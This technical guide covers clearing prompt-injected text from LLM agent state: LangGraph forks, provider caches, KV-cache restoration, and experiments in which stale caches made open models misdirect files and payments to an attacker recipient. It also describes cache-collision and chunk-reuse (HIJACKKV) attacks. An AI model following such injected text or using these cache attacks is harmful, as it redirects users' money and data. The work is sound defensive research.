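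Checkpoints may also be too coarse. In LangGraph, developers can nest one graph inside another, and by default the inner graph counts as a single step of the outer one. If the fetch, the summary and the proposal all happen inside an inner graph, the company can only return to a point before all three. It can return to a point between them if the inner graph has its own checkpoint history, but the developer has to set this up before the incident.

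In LangGraph, a node that pauses for a person's input pauses again on replay, so an approval given after reading a tainted proposal does not carry over automatically. If the agent asked for two inputs and the company forks from a checkpoint between them, the first answer is kept and the agent asks only for the second. The company should therefore check what the person had seen when giving the first answer.

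Zhang and Yang inspected LangGraph's saved state after forks in 45 attack cases and found that the injected text was gone from the current messages every time. The forks did not affect a KV cache kept outside LangGraph. Anthropic notes that rewinding files in its agent toolkit does not rewind the conversation.

### What the customer has to take on trust

If the provider computes the model's state only from the served request, text that is not in the request cannot affect the reply. After the rollback, a conversation that once contained the document can produce the same request as one that never did, in which case every possible reply has the same probability in both. This guarantee does not cover a paraphrase of the document in a retained message or anything the request includes by reference, such as a stored conversation or an encrypted reasoning item.

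A customer can check its own messages but cannot see whether the provider meets the condition. The most obvious worry is prompt caching, in which providers store computation from earlier requests to save time. The cache that Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes should be harmless here because it is content-addressed. The service computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything in the request up to a marked position, and reuses stored computation only if an earlier request left an entry with the same fingerprint. A change anywhere before the mark gives a different fingerprint. Entries that include the document may remain in storage for five minutes after their last use by default, or an hour at extra cost, but a request without the document does not match them.

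The marks also affect the cost of a rollback, because Anthropic stores an entry only at marked positions. If the company marks the end of the task before the document arrives, it can return to that point and reuse the stored work at a tenth of the normal input price. If the only mark is after the document, the shortened request won't match any stored entry and Anthropic will process it from the beginning, which is slower and more expensive but equally safe. OpenAI's *Compact a response* shows that developers can mark the end of a reusable beginning in a similar way. Anthropic's older guide, *Prompt Caching (beta)*, also states that different organisations never share caches and that caching does not affect the output.

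These are promises by the company that runs the service. Zhang and Yang used public documentation to survey how common systems treat their caches after a rollback. They class resending the full transcript as safe, but mark the hidden caches of commercial providers as "UNKNOWN" because they chose not to probe them intrusively. They tested a clean restart with models on their own hardware, where they controlled the cache. The test supports the guarantee when the condition holds, but it can't show that a particular provider meets the condition.

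Summaries are harder to notice than caches because they are a normal feature. OpenAI offers compaction, which keeps long conversations within the model's limit by replacing them with a shorter version, either on request or automatically at a set length. If compaction runs after the document arrives, the shorter version may include the claim that B is the payee, and deleting the original document from the message list won't remove that claim. The company therefore has to keep the uncompacted messages so that it can restore the conversation from before the compaction. A memory feature that carries notes from one conversation to the next would cause the same problem, and even a new conversation might then contain the claim.

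Logs are less of a danger to the model because they affect later replies only if a program includes them in a request. OpenAI's stored responses may hold the full text of the attack for weeks. Customers who don't want the provider to keep such records can seek different terms. Anthropic, for example, states that under a zero-retention arrangement it does not store data sent through its caching feature after returning the response. However, an operator investigating an incident may prefer to have the record.

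A customer can test a rollback by putting a random code word in a message, rolling back to before that message, and asking the model for the code word. If the model produces it, the code word survived the rollback, and the customer should check its own message list first, then stored conversations and reasoning items. If the model doesn't produce it, the customer has learned much less, because text can influence a model's output without being repeated in it. The test also covers only the settings in use that day, and a provider can change its caching or memory without any change in what the customer sends.

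## Restoring the key-value cache of a local model

A company that runs the model itself can read and change the cache, so it doesn't have to rely on a code word to find out whether old text is still there. It can return the cache to a restore point in three ways:

- A rebuild discards the cache and computes a new one from the retained transcript.
- Truncation cuts the existing cache back to an earlier length.
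- A snapshot is a copy of the cache that the operator made at the restore point and now puts back.

In the payment example, all three methods should leave only the cache entries for the 150 tokens of the policy and the task. When Zhang and Yang tried them, each method stopped the injected text from redirecting the file.

### The three procedures

In Hugging Face's Python library Transformers, the program passes the cache object to the model as `past_key_values` (*Cache strategies*). The default type is `DynamicCache`, which grows as the model processes tokens. The llama.cpp server, which runs models on ordinary computers, keeps one cache per slot, and each slot handles one conversation at a time.

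| Method | What the operator must have kept | Transformers | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | The transcript | Run the model on the transcript with a new `DynamicCache` | Send the transcript with `cache_prompt` set to false |
| Truncation | The length at the restore point | `cache.crop(150)` | `llama_memory_seq_rm` from position 150 to the end |
| Snapshot | A copy of the cache | `copy.deepcopy(cache)` | The slot actions `save` and `restore` |

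llama.cpp counts positions from zero, so removing position 150 and everything after it keeps the first 150 tokens. Its slot actions write the cache to a file and load it again, and they work only if the operator started the server with the option `--slot-save-path`.

Hugging Face's sample code uses the snapshot method to ask several questions after one shared introduction. It runs the model on the introduction once and makes a deep copy of the cache before each question. As with the message list, a plain assignment would not make a separate copy. For a rollback, the payments company copies the cache before it fetches the document. After an alarm, it continues from a copy of that snapshot, so the original is still available if the next document is also suspicious.

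With llama.cpp's server, an operator may not need a separate call to roll back the cache. Zhang and Yang report that the server compares each incoming request with the tokens in the slot and reuses the cache for the longest matching prefix. If the company resends the policy and the task with a new message, the first 150 tokens match, so the server keeps their cache entries, discards the later ones, and computes the rest of the request.

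The cache must be truncated to an exact length, and the transcript is not always a reliable guide to that length. Hugging Face warns that some chat templates drop tokens when they re-encode a conversation, such as the markers around a model's reasoning. If a template leaves out 40 reasoning tokens from an earlier response, the re-encoded transcript is 40 tokens shorter than the matching part of the cache, and a program that takes its length from the transcript will cut the cache 40 tokens too early. If a template adds tokens instead, the cut comes too late and the cache may keep the start of the injected text. It is safer to record the length of the cache itself when setting the restore point.

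An operator who did not record the length can try to work it out. In their experiments, Zhang and Yang formatted the conversation with the model's own template, with and without the next turn, and split it where the two token sequences first differed. In the payment example, comparing the conversation with and without the document would find the boundary in the same way, provided the re-encoded tokens match the ones the model originally processed.

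A restored cache holds keys and values but no prediction of the next token. If the company adds a message, the model produces a prediction by processing that message. To generate directly from the restore point, the company has to cut the cache back to 149 tokens and process token 150 again.

### Why truncation is exact

Let $C_n$ be the cache after $n$ tokens and $\Delta C_j$ the entries for token $j$. When the check flags the payment, the server holds

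$$C_{800} = [\,C_{150}\,;\,\Delta C_{151}\,;\,\dots\,;\,\Delta C_{800}\,].$$

Cutting the cache after entry 150 leaves $C_{150}$ exactly as the model computed it. Stored entries never depend on later tokens, so this is the state the model would have had without the document.

Truncation works even if the application sent the policy, the task and the document in a single request, so that the server never held $C_{150}$ on its own. It can therefore return the cache to any point between two tokens, whereas a snapshot can return it only to a point at which someone made a copy.

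The argument holds only if the cut comes before the first injected token and the cache is an append-only list. The second condition rules out some newer architectures.

Truncating a cache also does not necessarily erase the removed entries from memory. A program can shorten the cache by changing its recorded length and leave the old numbers in place until it needs the space. The model can't attend to them, but someone with access to the machine might be able to recover them.

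### How much a snapshot takes up

A typical open model with about 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, and stores each number in 16 bits. Every token needs both a key and a value in every head of every layer:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes} = 128\ \text{KiB}.$$

The cache for a conversation of 8,192 tokens then takes 1 GiB, some 30,000 times as much as the text, which takes about 32 KiB at roughly four characters per token. In the payment example, a snapshot of the first 150 tokens takes about 19 MiB and the full cache of 800 tokens takes 100 MiB, while the text of the whole conversation takes about 3 KB.

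Keeping a copy of the transcript from every turn takes almost no storage, but copies of the cache take much more. If a conversation grows evenly to 8,192 tokens over 20 turns and the operator takes a snapshot after each turn, the snapshots fill 10.5 GiB. If the operator instead rolls back by truncating the live cache, only that 1 GiB cache is needed, because every earlier state is the beginning of the current one. For an ordinary transformer, snapshots are mainly useful when the live cache might be lost or altered.

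Operators can move snapshots from the graphics card to main memory or disk, but restoring them still requires working space. *Bounded-State Restoration* (2026) points out that a restore may need temporary local memory as large as everything it is loading, and proposes passing the data through one small, fixed-size area instead.

### What else has to go back

The cache is only part of what a program needs to continue a conversation. Some of the other parts affect what the model generates, and some affect only speed:

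- The position counter. After a return to 150 tokens, the next token is number 151. If the counter still stands at 800, the model processes the new message as though 650 tokens separated it from the task. Nothing from the document remains, but the output may still differ from a clean run.
- The attention mask, which tells the model which entries it may use. Its length has to match the shortened cache plus the new tokens.
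- The sampler's record of recent tokens. Many programs lower the probability of words that the model has just used. A record that still covers the rejected proposal would make the model less likely to name B, so the deleted text would still affect the choice of payee.
- The state of the random number generator. An operator needs this to reproduce a run exactly. Without it, the replies still have the same probabilities as in a clean run, but the draws differ.
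- The grammar state. Programs that force the output into a fixed format track how far the current reply has got. If the rejected reply was halfway through a payment record, a new reply that starts from there will be malformed.
- A draft model's cache. Some systems speed up generation with a small model that proposes tokens for the main model to check. The small model has read the document too. With standard checking rules its proposals can't change which replies are likely, so a stale draft cache should only slow the system down.

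These consequences follow from how the components work, but that doesn't show how much each one would change a real conversation. Different parts of a program often hold these items, so a function that restores only the cache will miss them.

### Execution-state capsules

*Execution-State Capsules* (Su, 2026) describes a system that saves all of this model state as one object. Su's program uses a fixed set of memory areas to hold everything the model needs for its next step. A capsule is a copy of that set at a chosen point in the conversation. It holds the KV cache, the current position, a fingerprint of the tokens so far and the data that the model's built-in draft mechanism uses. To roll back, the program copies an earlier capsule back into those memory areas. Su's list does not include a random state, and the language-model tests did not need one because the model always output the most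 probable token.

The main tests used a version of Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 5090. Su compared a full prefill with restoring a capsule and then processing only the new text:

| Saved tokens | Capsule size | Time to copy back | First new token after full prefill | First new token after restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 160 MB | 0.3 ms | 200 ms | 51 ms |
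| 4,096 | 224 MB | 0.4 ms | 365 ms | 53 ms |
| 8,192 | 352 MB | 0.7 ms | 723 ms | 54 ms |
| 16,384 | 608 MB | 1.2 ms | 1,541 ms | 57 ms |

The sizes fit a fixed 96 MB plus about 32 KB per token. The per-token size is a quarter of the earlier calculation's because only some of this model's layers store entries for each token, and the program stores them in 8 bits. The copying times are for capsules already on the graphics card. Loading one from main memory or disk takes longer.

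For a short restore point like the payments company's, rebuilding the cache is simpler and causes little delay. Capsules make more sense for long histories and slow hardware. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, a full prefill of 16,384 tokens took almost 18 seconds, while the first token after a restore took about a quarter of a second.

Su tested whether the capsule was complete by saving one, running an unrelated prompt that overwrote all the live memory, and then restoring it. The model produced the same tokens as if the other prompt had never run. In a test closer to recovery from an attack, Su continued from a saved point with one text, returned to that point, and continued with a different text. The second continuation matched that of a model that had processed only the saved beginning and the second text. When Su restored the ordinary KV cache but not the fixed-size memory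 that this model's other layers keep, 47 of the next 48 tokens were wrong.

These results cover only Su's own software, running one conversation at a time. They show that the generated tokens matched, but Su does not claim that the underlying scores were bit-for-bit identical. A capsule works only with the exact weights, number format and software version that produced it, so updating the software makes old restore points unusable. A transcript remains usable after such an update, so it is worth keeping one even when capsules are in use.

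Su also compared capsules with the automatic cache in vLLM, a popular serving engine. The test repeatedly revisited a set of separate 2,048-token texts. On the RTX 5090, vLLM reused its cache when the texts totaled about 8,000 tokens but not when they totaled about 16,000, although its reported capacity was more than 34,000. Without reuse, the time to the first token rose from 144 ms to 519 ms. This did not happen on two machines with much more memory. A cache miss only slows a rollback, because vLLM's cache is content-addressed and a miss triggers a fresh prefill.

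### Restore points that already contain the injected text

If the company takes its snapshot after the document arrives, restoring the snapshot brings back all 500 tokens of the document, and a comparison with the saved copy will show a perfect match.

A contaminated snapshot can also contaminate other conversations. Su's system can start several conversations from one capsule, and a team can share capsules on disk. If a capsule includes injected text, so will every conversation that starts from it. After an incident, an operator should therefore repair the conversation where the compromise was suspected, and also find and delete every snapshot taken since the document arrived.

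### Caches that discard entries

To save memory, some systems limit the number of cache entries and discard the ones that seem least useful. This is called eviction, and it breaks the assumption that the cache only grows.

Bui, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cache What Lasts*, describe eviction with a variable $\alpha_{ti}$, which is 1 if the entry for token $i$ is still in the cache at step $t$ and 0 if it is gone. A discarded entry never comes back, so

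$$\alpha_{ti} \ge \alpha_{t+1,\,i}.$$

Suppose the operator wants to go back from step 800 to step 150. The clean state contains the entries with $\alpha_{150,i} = 1$, but the cache now contains only those with $\alpha_{800,i} = 1$, which may be fewer. Truncation removes the document's entries but can't recover any policy entries the system has discarded since step 150.

The document can influence which entries the system discards. Most eviction methods keep the entries that recent tokens have attended to, as Bui and colleagues explain, and a distracting passage can draw attention away from a token that matters later. In the payment example, suppose the limit is 600 entries. By token 800 the system has discarded 200, and if 60 of them belonged to the policy and the task, truncation leaves 90 of the original 150. The cache no longer holds anything about payee B, but part of the rule that names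 payee A is missing. An attacker might write a document for this purpose, though this is an inference from how the methods work and nobody is known to have done it.

Bui and colleagues propose using a small network to score each token when it enters the cache. The score $\beta_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and decays to $\beta_i^{\,t-i}$ after $t-i$ steps. When the cache is full, the system discards the entry with the lowest current score. Later text does not change an earlier token's score, but it takes up space in the same cache. Injected text with high scores would still push out parts of the policy, so truncating the cache would not exactly restore its earlier state here either.

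The missing entries may matter more than their share of the attention weight. In *MOMENTKV*, Li, Li and Lan (2026) measured this in Llama-3-8B with a context of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 128 cache entries. On average, the discarded entries had received less than 8% of the attention weight, but losing them changed the output of the attention step by more than 20%.

Their own method compensates by keeping running totals over the discarded entries. For each attention head it stores how many there are, the sums of their keys and values, and the sum

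$$S = \sum_{i \in E} v_i k_i^{\top},$$

where $E$ is the set of discarded tokens. At each step the model uses these totals to estimate what the missing entries would have contributed. This would defeat truncation in a different way. If the system has already discarded some of the document's entries, their keys and values are part of the totals, and cutting the list of remaining entries does not take them out. To subtract them, the operator would need the original vectors, which no longer exist. The model would continue to receive an approximate contribution from the document even though the cache had no entry for it. This too is an inference from the published method, not a measured result.

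In both cases, restoring a snapshot from before the document arrived solves the problem if the snapshot includes the totals. Rebuilding the cache from the clean transcript also works, because the system then makes its eviction decisions again without the document.

### Compressed caches

Operators can also save memory by quantising the cache, or storing each number in fewer bits. Hugging Face offers versions that use 2, 4 or 8 bits. Quantisation loses precision, but this does not by itself harm a rollback. If the system compresses an entry once and never changes it, truncation leaves that compressed entry as it was.

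Removing new entries from the cache may not restore the old ones if the system has compressed them again together. Quantisation usually divides numbers into groups, and the largest number in a group determines how coarse the rounding is. Suppose a 4-bit format allows whole steps from −7 to 7. If the largest value in a group is 7, each step is 1, and the system stores 3.2 as 3. If a token from the document then adds a value of 14 to the group, the step becomes 2, and the system stores the earlier 3 as 4 (assuming it rounds halves to the nearest even step). Removing the document's token afterwards does not change the 4 back to a 3.

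Whether this can happen depends on how a program groups entries and when it compresses them. Systems that keep the newest entries at full precision and compress them later in batches need particular care, because the restore point may fall inside a batch. The error would probably be small, and it is hard to see how an attacker would control it, but the restored state would not exactly match the clean one. A snapshot avoids the problem if it was made before the document arrived and copies the compressed numbers unchanged.

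### Rounding differences

A rebuild and a snapshot of the same 150 tokens should be equal, but they may differ slightly because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In half precision, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first and then adding their sum to 2,048 gives 2,050.

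The order of addition can depend on how many tokens the server processes at once. The model generated its earlier responses one token at a time, but a rebuild processes those tokens together. The server may also combine a request with those of other users or split a long prompt into chunks. An engine can avoid this variation by always adding in the same order, whatever the batch size, but this usually makes it slower.

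Su found a case in which the chunks affected the output. Some layers of the Qwen model summarise the text chunk by chunk. If a restore point fell inside a chunk, continuing from it split the text differently from a full prefill, and the small rounding differences grew as the model generated more tokens. Su's solution is to move the restore point back to the last chunk boundary,

$$P' = \lfloor P/C \rfloor \cdot C,$$

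where $P$ is the intended restore point and $C$ is the chunk size, and to process the few remaining tokens again. With this rule, the tokens matched those from a full prefill at every length tested. For a restore point of 150 and chunks of 64 tokens, the capsule would cover 128 tokens and the program would process the other 22 again. It's important to round down. Rounding up to 192 would put the first 42 tokens of the document in the snapshot.

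A rounding difference after a rebuild is not a trace of the attack, because the rebuild never receives the document. With truncation, however, if the policy and the document went through the same prefill, the document's length may have affected how the server divided the work, which could have changed the last digits of the policy's entries. The document's wording could not have this effect. This is also an inference, and it matters mainly to an operator who expects two caches to match bit for bit.

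### What local control adds

Comparing cache states usually requires a second run on the clean history, but a company returning to an earlier point can compare hashes instead. It computes a hash of the 150 cache entries and the position counter at the restore point, and computes it again after truncating the cache. If the two hashes match, the cache has returned to its earlier state for all practical purposes. This check reads only about 19 MiB of data.

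Checking only the cache's length is quicker but much weaker, because a cache built from the wrong text can have the right number of entries. The hash would give false alarms after a rebuild unless the engine always rounds the same way. If it doesn't, the company can compare the numbers themselves and allow a small tolerance, but this requires a saved copy of the cache, not just its hash. None of these checks can establish that the restore point was clean.

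A customer of a hosted model can't do any of this, but correctly resending the message history gives a result just as clean as a correct local restore. A company that runs the model locally can prove that the document is gone, while the customer has to trust the provider. The company's own program must also keep the cache consistent with the transcript.

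## When the transcript is clean and the cached state is not

Suppose the payments company's application removes the document, the summary and the proposal from its message list but keeps the cache object from those turns. The transcript now has 150 tokens and the cache has 800. The application then sends a short message asking the model to choose the payee and pay. The model processes it as a continuation of all 800 tokens, so the money may still go to B even though the request in the company's log has nothing wrong in it.

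Zhang and Yang deliberately created this failure to measure how often it changes a model's behavior. Their experiment is the most direct test of the question so far.

### What the attacker needs

For this attack to work, the model must read text that an attacker wrote, and that text must become part of work the application has not yet accepted. The application must then reject the work and drop it from the transcript, while the program that runs the model keeps the cache, usually to save time. The same session must later take a sensitive action.

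The attacker supplies only the text. An honest application does everything else as part of its normal behaviour, and the attacker doesn't need to trigger the rollback or even know about it. Because the cache is retained, an injection can still take effect after a check has caught it.

In the experiment, the program that delivered the confidential file could reach any recipient, and only the policy in the system text limited it to finance-desk. Zhang and Yang chose this design because many real agents have broader access than any one task requires. A fixed list of permitted recipients, enforced in code outside the model, would have blocked every misdirected delivery they counted. The payments company has such a check, but it is still exposed wherever the right action depends on judgement rather than a fixed rule.

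### Four runs with the same last message

A model that misbehaves after a rollback might be reacting to injected text that is still somewhere in the request. To rule this out, Zhang and Yang ran each case in four ways, which they call arms:

| Arm | What the cache holds before the last message | What the model then processes |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | System text, task and injected text | The last message |
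| Fresh | System text and task | The last message |
| Cold | Nothing | System text, task and last message in one pass |
| Text-present | Nothing | System text, task, injected text and last message in one pass |

The last message told the model to choose a recipient and deliver the file. In all 63 attack cases, the stale and fresh arms received exactly the same tokens at this step, and those tokens did not include the attacker's recipient, red-canary. Any difference between the arms therefore came from the cache. Each attack case also had a control in which the injected text named the approved recipient.

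With the stale cache, the model sent the file to red-canary in 25 of 63 cases. In the fresh and cold arms it never did, and all 63 controls were safe. The results varied greatly between models, with nine cases for each:

| Model | Stale cache | Stale cache, with a warning in the system text | Fresh cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 | 2 | 0 |
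| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts were 7, 8 and 10 of 21, from the mildest wording to the strongest. Tool results were the most effective source, with 10 of 21, followed by user turns with 8 and documents with 7.

The stale arm gave the same outcome as the text-present arm in every case. This is expected from how the cache works, because the model processes the same tokens in the same order in both arms, but in two steps instead of one. The figure of 25 in 63 therefore measures how easily these seven models follow injected text. Other models would give a different figure, and a model that ignores injected text in its prompt should also ignore it in a stale cache.

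The experiment's new findings are that correctly editing the transcript gave no protection and that the failure leaves no sign in the request. A filter that scanned every message the application sent after the rollback would have found nothing in any of the 63 cases.

### Controls and variations

The stale cache is longer than the fresh one, so the last message comes later in the sequence. To check whether this mattered, Zhang and Yang replaced only the tokens of the attacker's recipient with the same number of neutral tokens, leaving the length and all other positions unchanged. The model had sent the file to red-canary in 25 cases, and after the replacement it did so in none of them. But the model could hardly have produced the name red-canary without having read it, so the matched controls are better evidence against a length effect. In those controls, the cache also held an extra message,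 which named finance-desk, and the model still chose the right recipient.

A later experiment repeated the comparison of stale and fresh caches with five kinds of action: sending a message, making a payment, sending an email, deleting a file and uploading credentials. In the four models that had followed the injected text before, the stale cache changed the action in 128 of 180 cases (71%). That rate applies only to models chosen because they were susceptible. The stale cache changed 28 of 36 payments, a rate similar to those for messages and emails, and 22 of 36 file deletions. It changed none of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 45 actions. Qwen2.5-14B had failed only once in the first experiment but failed in 11 of 45 cases here, so a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict results on others.

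The main tests always took the model's most probable token. With sampling, Phi-3.5-mini sent the file to the attacker from a stale cache in all 180 runs at temperature 0.3 and in 178 of 180 at temperature 0.7. It never did so from a fresh cache. All nine injected texts had already worked on this model without sampling. The runs show that the earlier outcomes didn't depend on small differences in token probability, but not how often sampling would change the result in a more resistant model.

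The effect also appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The model followed the injected text in all nine cases with a stale cache and in none with a fresh one. This was expected, because the attention layers of such a model keep an ordinary KV cache.

### How an ordinary program ends up with a stale cache

Zhang and Yang reproduced the failure in three more realistic settings, because a stale cache built by hand may show little about real software.

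The simplest test used only the documented way to continue a conversation in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The program passes each new turn's tokens to the model with the cache object from the previous turn, and the library places the new tokens after whatever the cache already holds. To reject a turn, the program deleted it from its message list but left the cache unchanged, as a developer might. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B sent the file to the attacker in all nine of their cases, and DeepSeek's model did so in none, just as before.

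They also wrote a small agent application that stores a cache for each session. It loads the policy and the task, explores untrusted material without adding it to the official transcript, rejects that material, and then prompts the model for a decision. One version left the cache unchanged when it rejected the material, and it misdirected the file in 25 of 63 cases. Each model's count matched its count in the laboratory test. The other version rebuilt the cache when it rejected the material, and it misdirected no files.

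The third setting used LangGraph's forks, which left a clean message history. The models still sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases because LangGraph didn't control the cache. Rebuilding the cache as part of the same rollback reduced this to 0 of 45. Zhang and Yang don't regard the failure as a fault in LangGraph, which doesn't guarantee that a model's cache will be restored. The library that holds the cache also works as documented. The failure arises because a developer who combines the two can reasonably assume that the rollback covers both.

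These tests show that a developer can produce the fault by following the documentation, so any application that keeps a cache between turns is worth checking for it. None of the tests found the fault in a product in use. One easy check is to compare the number of cache entries with the number of tokens in the transcript. After the payments company's rollback, the cache has 800 entries and the transcript has 150 tokens, a difference much too large for a chat template to explain.

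### Warnings, restores and their cost

The warning in the table above is the standing instruction to ignore rolled-back content. It reduced misdirected deliveries from 25 to 14 out of 45. Most of the improvement came from Phi-3.5-mini, while GLM-4-9B failed every time even though the warning also included an instruction to deliver only to the approved recipient.

Restoring the cache worked in every case. After a rebuild (the fresh arm above), 0 of 63 deliveries were misdirected. With truncation and with snapshots, the count was 0 of 36 each across the four susceptible models.

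An operator could also clear the cache of the whole server, but this makes every other customer's next request slower. Zhang and Yang estimated the cost from timings on one serving engine, where a prefill of $n$ tokens took about

$$t(n) = 16.17 + 0.0127\,n \ \text{milliseconds}.$$

At that rate, the payments company could rebuild its 150 tokens in about 18 ms. For three larger settings, they compared rebuilding one session with clearing everything:

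| Setting | Rebuild one session | Clear the whole cache |
|---|---|---|
| Shared server, 64 customers | 101 ms | 6,481 ms |
| Agent sessions, 32 customers | 2,301 ms | 73,620 ms |
| One session of 128,000 tokens | 1,620 ms | 1,620 ms |

The last column adds up the delays of all customers, so 6,481 ms is 64 delays of 101 ms each. The advantage of the local fix is the number of customers it leaves alone, which doesn't depend on the hardware.

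The times are much less certain. The measurements stopped at 960 tokens, and the 128,000-token session is more than 130 times as long. Zhang and Yang describe a straight-line extension as a lower bound because prefill time grows faster than the length of the text. The time also depends on hardware and model size. The formula gives about 224 ms for 16,384 tokens, but in Su's tests a 27-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card took 1,541 ms.

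The study is a preprint that tested open models of up to 36 billion parameters, using synthetic prompts and invented recipients. It did not cover commercial models or models with other kinds of memory. A stale cache could change actions much less often in the best current models, but it contains the rejected text whatever the model.

### Why a content-addressed cache is different

A retained handle is exposed because the program looks up the cache by session. A request to continue session 17 uses the same cache even if someone has edited that session's transcript. With a content-addressed cache, the server looks up the cache by the request's tokens instead.

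vLLM does this in blocks. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, a block typically holds 16 tokens, and the server keeps a map from hashes to blocks. The hash of a block covers its own tokens and also the hash of the block before it:

$$H_b = \operatorname{hash}(H_{b-1},\, x_{16b-15}, \dots, x_{16b}).$$

Because of this chain, a hash identifies everything from the start of the request to the end of the block. (vLLM adds a few other items to the hash where they affect the computation, such as which adapter is in use. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour.)

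In the payment example, the policy and the task fill nine complete blocks, which cover tokens 1 to 144. In the old request, the tenth block (tokens 145 to 160) held the last six tokens of the task and the first ten of the document. When the company sends the policy, the task and a new message, the first nine hashes match and the server reuses those blocks. The tenth block now contains part of the new message, so its hash is different and the server computes it from scratch.

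Even if the new message contained a 16-token block identical to one in the document, the hashes would not match, because the text before the two blocks is different. The document's blocks may remain in memory until the server needs the space, but a request can reuse them only if it repeats the conversation up to that point, including the document.

SGLang, another open-source engine, gets the same result with a radix tree. Each path from the root represents a sequence of tokens, and the server matches an incoming request against a path until the tokens differ. It then has to compute everything after that point anew.

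This protection depends on different texts having different hashes. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers found ways to give two inputs the same hash, so that a later request picked up cache entries an attacker had prepared. Stronger hash functions prevent this. So does a salt, an extra value mixed into the hash to keep one customer's entries from matching another's.

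Zhang and Yang surveyed common systems to see which kind of cache they use by default:

| System | What it reuses after the transcript has changed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM prefix caching | Blocks that match the new request | Exempt |
| SGLang | The matching path in its tree | Exempt |
| llama.cpp server | The longest matching beginning in the slot | Exempt, unless the application saves a slot and reloads it after the rollback |
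| Applications that resend the full transcript every turn | Nothing, as the server recomputes the text | Exempt |
| Transformers, with a cache carried from turn to turn | The whole cache | Exposed |
| Session handles and agent-memory caches | The whole cache | Exposed |
| LangGraph checkpoints | Not applicable, as LangGraph doesn't manage the cache | Exposed when combined with a retained handle |
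| Hidden caches of commercial providers | Not visible from outside | Unknown |

The survey's exposed ratings come from direct tests, but its exempt ratings come from public documentation. It covers how software behaves by default, not how many applications behave that way. Large services mostly run exempt engines. Retained handles are more likely in programs written around a local model to speed up responses in long conversations.

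### Bugs in the serving engine

The exempt ratings depend on the engine working as designed. To save memory, an engine such as vLLM lets many requests share one pool of blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. An error in this bookkeeping can give a correct request the wrong cache entries without causing a crash.

In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 such bugs from the repair histories of vLLM (7) and SGLang (22). Their checking tool then found eight more. In one of the 29, the server marked a block as free although the prefix cache still pointed to it. The next request overwrote the block with entries for its own text. Any later request whose beginning matched the old text would then get entries computed from the other request's text.

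This kind of bug can survive a rollback. Suppose it damaged the cached block for the first 16 tokens of the payments company's policy. The company clears its message history and resends the policy and the task. Because the tokens match, the server reuses the damaged block, and the same error affects the new conversation. I infer this from how the bug works; Cheong and colleagues did not test rollbacks. At least two of the bugs they list occur when a client aborts or cancels a request, as an operator does on seeing a suspicious reply.

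A user can trigger some of these errors with ordinary requests. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a program that sends many overlapping requests to a server, varies their timing and checks for anomalies. They report 15 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, although their breakdown by type adds up to 13. Seven of the vulnerabilities let one request disturb another's state, and the engines' developers confirmed all seven.

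The paper measured how one such bug in vLLM or SGLang affected another user who was asking Qwen3-8B mathematics questions, but it withholds the exact trigger. The answers were stable when the user was alone on the server or shared it with a normal request. When a triggering request ran at the same time, some answers became wrong but were still fluent and well formatted. The main text does not report how often this happened.

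The attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. Zhao and colleagues tried three unrelated triggering texts, and each affected user got exactly the same corrupted output every time. The practical danger for an operator is misdiagnosis. A payment to an unexpected payee looks like prompt injection, so the company might spend days searching its documents for injected text that they don't contain.

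### Reusing text outside its original context

Prefix caching helps only when two requests begin with the same text. Some newer systems store the cache entries of separate chunks of text, such as a company's list of common questions, and reuse them wherever the chunk appears. LMCache, a commercial product, offers this.

Reusing a chunk's cached entries after different text breaks the rule that makes a prefix cache safe, because those entries depend on the text before the chunk. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, found that reused keys typically differed from the correct ones by about 50% and reused values by about 25%. A difference of 20% was enough to change a model's output. Even without an attacker, plain chunk reuse reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 73% to 58% on one question-answering test.

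An attacker can exploit this through normal use of a service that shares its cache between customers. The attacker sends a request that puts specially chosen text before a commonly used chunk, and the server stores the chunk's entries, which that text has influenced. When another customer later sends the same chunk, the server reuses those entries, even though the customer's request contains no malicious text.

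In simulated serving systems with models of about 8 billion parameters, a single attempt at the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 94% of the time on average. Those tests assumed that the attacker had a copy of the same model. When Zhang and colleagues prepared the text on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against Llama-3.3-70B, the chosen answer appeared about 37% of the time.

Some systems recompute part of each reused chunk to recover accuracy, but this weakens the attack only gradually. On average, the attack still succeeded in 70% of cases when the system recomputed 30% of the reused entries, and in 39% when it recomputed half. In a test of better ways to pick the entries, the attack succeeded in 11.5% to 13% of cases even when the system recomputed 80% of them.

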